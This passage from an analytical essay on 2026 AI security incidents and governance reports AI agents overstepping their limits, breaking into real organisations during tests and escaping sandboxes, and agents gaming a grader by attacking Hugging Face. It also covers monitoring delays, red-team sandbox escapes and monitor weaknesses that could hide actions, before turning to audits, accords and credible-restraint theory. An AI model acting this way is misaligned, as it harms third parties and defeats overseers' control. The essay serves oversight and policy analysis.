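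### Anthropic's tests were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

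Anthropic had asked the models to complete "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The exercises ran in the security company Irregular's environment. Anthropic believed this environment was offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dates the break-ins to between April and July, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months.

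SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that six runs caused the compromises, four of them affecting the same organisation. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. At this rate, a developer that ran 100,000 tests with the same mistake would expect about four break-ins. The rate could be much higher on difficult tasks, since many of the runs may have given the model little reason to look outside the test environment.

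A model may also treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise. A written limit to "the practice systems" does not help much if the model cannot distinguish those systems from others.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training, which the network was supposed to prevent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the agent used its access to question a public chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch, adds that this caused a leak.

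The known harm was much smaller than in July, but OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Straits Times does not explain how the company noticed the escape. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started on about the day of the escape. Detection was evidently faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

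### Missing barriers and weak barriers

Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier that its staff thought was there, and OpenAI's September barrier had a gap because someone had misconfigured it. A simple check can catch many such mistakes. Before each test, a small program inside the environment tries to contact several outside addresses by each of the usual routes, and the test starts only if every attempt fails. This check would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection, because it tests the network itself and doesn't depend on two companies having understood each other.

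OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed the same check in July, because its direct connection to the internet was blocked. Finding a weakness in a barrier that works as designed requires an attacker about as capable as the model the barrier has to contain. OpenAI now uses teams of its strongest models to try to escape from its research systems. During the September pause, these models escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used.

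One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February but had not released a new version, apparently because nobody yet knew it was a security problem. An AI developer's barrier can therefore depend on the release schedule of outside programmers who don't know about the test.

OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is encouraging, but there may be routes that are harder to exploit. A model still in training may also become better at finding them than the models that tested the barrier.

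### Why penalties do not deter an agent

Fear of prison, dismissal or a lawsuit may deter a person from breaking into a company's computers. An agent has no job or savings to lose and is not a party to any contract. Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement could lead to consequences for OpenAI, but not for the agents.

The nearest equivalent to a penalty is a model's score in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that cheating became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. ExploitGym then supplied tasks that encouraged cheating. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear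 there as one that an OpenAI model had solved.

Many agents already had the correct answer but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to pass this check, although OpenAI's version of the grader did not include it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A threat to punish malice would not have addressed the cause of the attacks.

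OpenAI is adding graders that penalise cheating and reward an agent for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. This should help later models behave better, but it cannot stop an agent that is already misbehaving, and it works only on cheating that the graders detect. Penalties for companies are still useful, because the people who decide how much to spend on isolation respond to them.

### Pauses, monitoring and what has resumed

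OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and all training and use of the research model on 25 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August. High-risk code now has to run on isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls.

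The company also expanded its monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the agents being monitored. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore have an hour before anyone stops it, which is about as long as the model that posted to GitHub needed to find its way out.

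Automatic shutdown removes some of this delay. OpenAI published measures on 18 November under which a training job stops by itself if monitoring shows that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This switch is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own.

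OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

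By December 2026, OpenAI had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training now takes place without live internet access. The company never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which had sometimes gone beyond its permitted task in tests, but it had released the later GPT-6.2 Astra to approved customers. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so Hugging Face was one of many affected.

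After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily halted some training and tightened its security. InfoCom reports that the company also decided to delay the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, though Anthropic said this decision was unrelated to any security incident.

### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

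According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposed guidelines include checking for training tasks that reward cheating, repeatedly trying to break the sandbox, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover the risks of using a finished model.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those responsible for the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This is a sensible use of sanctions, since managers, unlike agents, can lose a bonus. But the reviewers all work for the same company and face the same pressure to release models, so their judgements may not be very independent. The guidelines also include a technical barrier that pauses the run automatically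 if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Around the start of December its leaders proposed a shared standard requiring every company to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of ability. OpenAI complained that it had borne the burden of pausing without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Its proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the shared standard.

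## Arguments over whether rules can replace barriers

OpenAI wants a shared safety standard for every frontier developer, which would depend on the companies obeying it. Supporters of rules think that inspections and penalties can make companies comply without the burdens that locks place on honest users. Supporters of barriers reply that a company or government keeps a promise only while it has reason to, and that a more powerful model can change those reasons.

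### What people can judge

People applying a rule can consider facts that no mechanism detects. In July, for example, the safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigators. An employee of the provider could have called Hugging Face, confirmed the emergency and approved the requests.

People applying rules can also adapt to emergencies that the designer of a lock did not foresee. But they can judge badly, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June when they advised that ExploitGym could continue despite an alert.

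Courts and voters can correct some of these mistakes. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democracies are well placed to govern powerful AI because they have independent oversight and can change course through elections. The midterm elections of November 2026 offer an early test. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

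President Trump opposes binding AI regulation and can veto it. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, an override that all of them supported would still be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Voters may need several elections to change the rules, while a new frontier model arrives every few months.

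### Audits, penalties and insurance

Rules are more convincing when outsiders can check whether a company follows them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. If penalties backed the audits, a dishonest developer would expect to lose more from a breach than it gained, and honest developers could carry on working.

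Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by skipping a required test and releasing a model a month early, and would keep that money even if caught. If auditors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $800 million for the breach to lose money on average. If they catch four in five, a fine over $250 million is enough. Better auditing can therefore make much smaller fines an effective deterrent, without locking the developer out of its own model.

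Penalties after the fact work less well when a single breach could be catastrophic. A fine that deters 99 companies out of 100 would work well against false advertising, but not against a model that could help somebody start a pandemic. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. It calls for licences, independent tests before deployment and a public authority able to halt dangerous work.

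An auditor also needs a way to make a company act on the findings. In the example above, even perfect auditing achieves little if the fine is zero. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She has also warned of capture, in which overseers come to serve the companies they oversee.

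*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it insures. It would enforce safety standards and have the companies review one another's incidents, with their own money at stake. If six developers shared every loss equally, each would pay a sixth of the cost of a rival's accident, so it would have good reason to examine the rival's safeguards closely. But each would also pay only a sixth of the cost of its own accident, so the insurer's standards would have to be strict enough to outweigh the temptation to take more risks.

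### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

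In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. Common Dreams equates self-regulation with no regulation. The accord is a little better than no regulation, because the companies have since promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, and outsiders can check whether they do. The accord may make breaches easier to discover, but so far the only penalty for them is embarrassment.

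Several bipartisan bills would go further. Tam's *United States* lists proposals for mandatory audits, incident reports, tests before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for a mandatory framework for how developers build and release their most advanced models.

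The shutdown proposals combine a rule with a barrier, because a law would require a shutdown switch and somebody would have to decide who may press it.

Some states have already passed laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

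### Raising the cost of a breach or ruling it out

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a harder case, in which the party making the promise may later become too powerful for anyone to punish. They ask how the United States could convince rival countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it fails, a rival might start a war to stop the United States from developing such AI.

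A promise can be backed by a costly signal or a foreclosure guarantee. Some costly signals make breaking the promise harmful to whoever made it. For example, a president can make a commitment publicly, so that the country's reputation would suffer if the government broke it. A foreclosure guarantee makes breaking the promise extremely difficult or impossible. Audits and fines work like costly signals of this kind, while a perfect technical barrier would be a foreclosure guarantee.

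In Patell and Guest's simplest model, a government that breaks its promise gains *V* and incurs a penalty *m*. It keeps the promise if *V* ≤ *m*. Suppose the penalty is 50 and the gain today is 30, so the government keeps its word. It then develops AI that would let it dominate its rivals, and the gain rises to 500, so the penalty no longer deters it. The penalty may also shrink, because a dominant country has less reason to care what others think of it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem.

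Spending money now to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from being believed, and so would spend the same amount.

The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, after an election or because its leaders change their minds. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if the United States turned on it, and 100 by starting a preventive war. Waiting is better only if the chance of a change for the worse is below 100/1,000, or 10%. At 12%, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 120, so it attacks, even though the current American government is sincere. This calculation assumes that the penalty for breaking the rules is too small to restrain an aggressive government. With a large enough penalty, the change in intentions would not matter.

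An imperfect measure can still be valuable. With the same numbers, if inspections and public commitments lower the rival's estimate from 12% to 8%, they prevent the war without making anything impossible. Patell and Guest similarly think several weak measures together might be enough, as long as rivals are uncertain about what American AI can do and how the government would use it.

Hardware such as guarantee processors might one day keep AI systems from acquiring particularly threatening abilities, but a system without those abilities might still help with general research that leads to new weapons. Rivals would also need assurance that the United States had no secret data centres and that today's restricted systems would not help build unrestricted successors.

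One of their more speculative ideas is a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Its owner would have reason to fake an attack, and the enemy would have reason to hide one. They think a weapon that won't work in certain places would be easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location.

Another idea is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This penalty does not depend on anyone's opinion of the United States, but the host would have to act before the United States, a much stronger country, took the chips back.

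Internal usage policies are more practical. The government could write down who may use a model whose restrictions have been removed, audit each removal, and require a public procedure for changing how its models should behave. Patell and Guest expect these policies to be a "minor, but nonzero" deterrent to breaking the promise. An official who wanted to misuse a model would have to get around them and might leave a record, which would give colleagues a chance to object. The policies would not stop a government whose leaders all agreed to ignore them.

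### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies also face a version of the power-shift problem. Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind and leave less careful developers to set the pace.

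The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from its rivals' models. An earlier version of the policy already contained a form of it, and *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises that version for letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or nearly reached, a dangerous level of ability without adequate protection. But every company can make the same argument, and no company will pause if they all do.

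Pausing also becomes more expensive as a company grows. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $800 million a week, whether or not the company is training a new model. Anthropic could still use the computers to serve customers, so a pause in training would not waste the whole amount, but the bills make a long pause much harder to afford.

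Anthropic changed its rule openly and broke no law. Outsiders could criticise the change but not prevent it. Changing a statute, or a contract with an outside party, would have required someone else's consent.

Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge, it temporarily halted some training later that year, after its own security incidents. But the company itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

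### Power in the hands of the key holder

A barrier that Anthropic could not lift would have prevented this change, but it would have given someone else power over Anthropic. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* warns that if regulators held back several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would gain great power. The eventual release would bring a sudden jump in ability instead of gradual improvements that society could adapt to.

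In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, calls licensing "simply too deep a concentration of power" over a technology with so many uses. He would rather have private organisations do much of the checking of developers' safety claims. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks governments will take more control of frontier AI whatever their critics say. He accepts that the security risks are real but fears that the resulting power could become entrenched, so he wants security measures that also distribute some of that power.

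Their concern is justified, but it applies to rules as well as locks, because a secret rule can give officials as much discretion as a secret key. The government had no key to Fable 5 in June, yet it decided who could use the model. Ball's newsletter complained at the time that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved (Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*).

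One reply is to split the key among several independent holders, though they would hardly be independent if the same government appointed them all.

Another reply is to publish the rules that the key holder must follow. Tech Policy Press's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that a developer facing a restriction should receive the decision and a written explanation of the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow omissions for national security. The developer should also know how to get the restriction lifted and be able to appeal to a different authority. These requirements would have helped Anthropic challenge the June order.

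Outside auditors could then compare the key holder's decisions with the published rules. They could check, for example, whether Anthropic takes longer to approve security companies that compete with it. The auditors would need to see rejected applications as well as approved ones, since a biased key holder could follow the rules for everyone it approved and break them when rejecting others.

Public rules and audits can restrain a key holder only if somebody enforces them. A barrier therefore still requires trust, but it can reduce the number of people who must be trusted. Auditing five key holders is far easier than auditing a million users, although corruption among the five would do far more damage.

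### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons raise the same problem of restraining the people who hold the codes. Patell and Guest point out that permissive action links, the coded locks on these weapons, constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. They still find the locks somewhat encouraging, as evidence that a state can credibly lock some of its own weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private organisations do much of its development, and experts disagree about its risks.

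Models can be copied, and this is probably the difference that most weakens the case for imitating coded locks. One stolen set of readable weights can become any number of copies, so a lock on a model has to work every time, at least until the model is no longer dangerous or others have released something equally capable.

The number of lawful uses matters almost as much. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to detonate a nuclear weapon, but a lock on a commercial model that wrongly refused one request in a thousand would inconvenience many people. AI companies cannot give a code to every well-meaning virologist while keeping it from all attackers, so they have to rely on credentials and guesswork.

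Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons that his own government had built and owned, whereas a government that wants a lock on a frontier model has to persuade or compel a private company. That company usually knows far more than the government about how the model works and how to get around the lock.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite such differences, because researchers do more than copy nuclear policies. They also borrow precise concepts, learn from failures and cite past proposals to get ambitious ideas taken seriously. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably object to chip locks for the same reason if only the United States controlled them.

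The review also covers research by Ding on how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Sharing complex technology required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rivals who wanted to share an AI lock would have the same difficulty, particularly if explaining the lock revealed how their best models or chips worked.

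The always/never trade-off applies to AI with little adjustment. So does the advice to keep the key away from the locked object, except when a model is running. The lesson about inspection may be the most useful, because it doesn't depend on bombs and models being similar. An auditor who reads only an AI company's published policy would miss the kind of weakness that Holifield's subcommittee found by visiting the bases.
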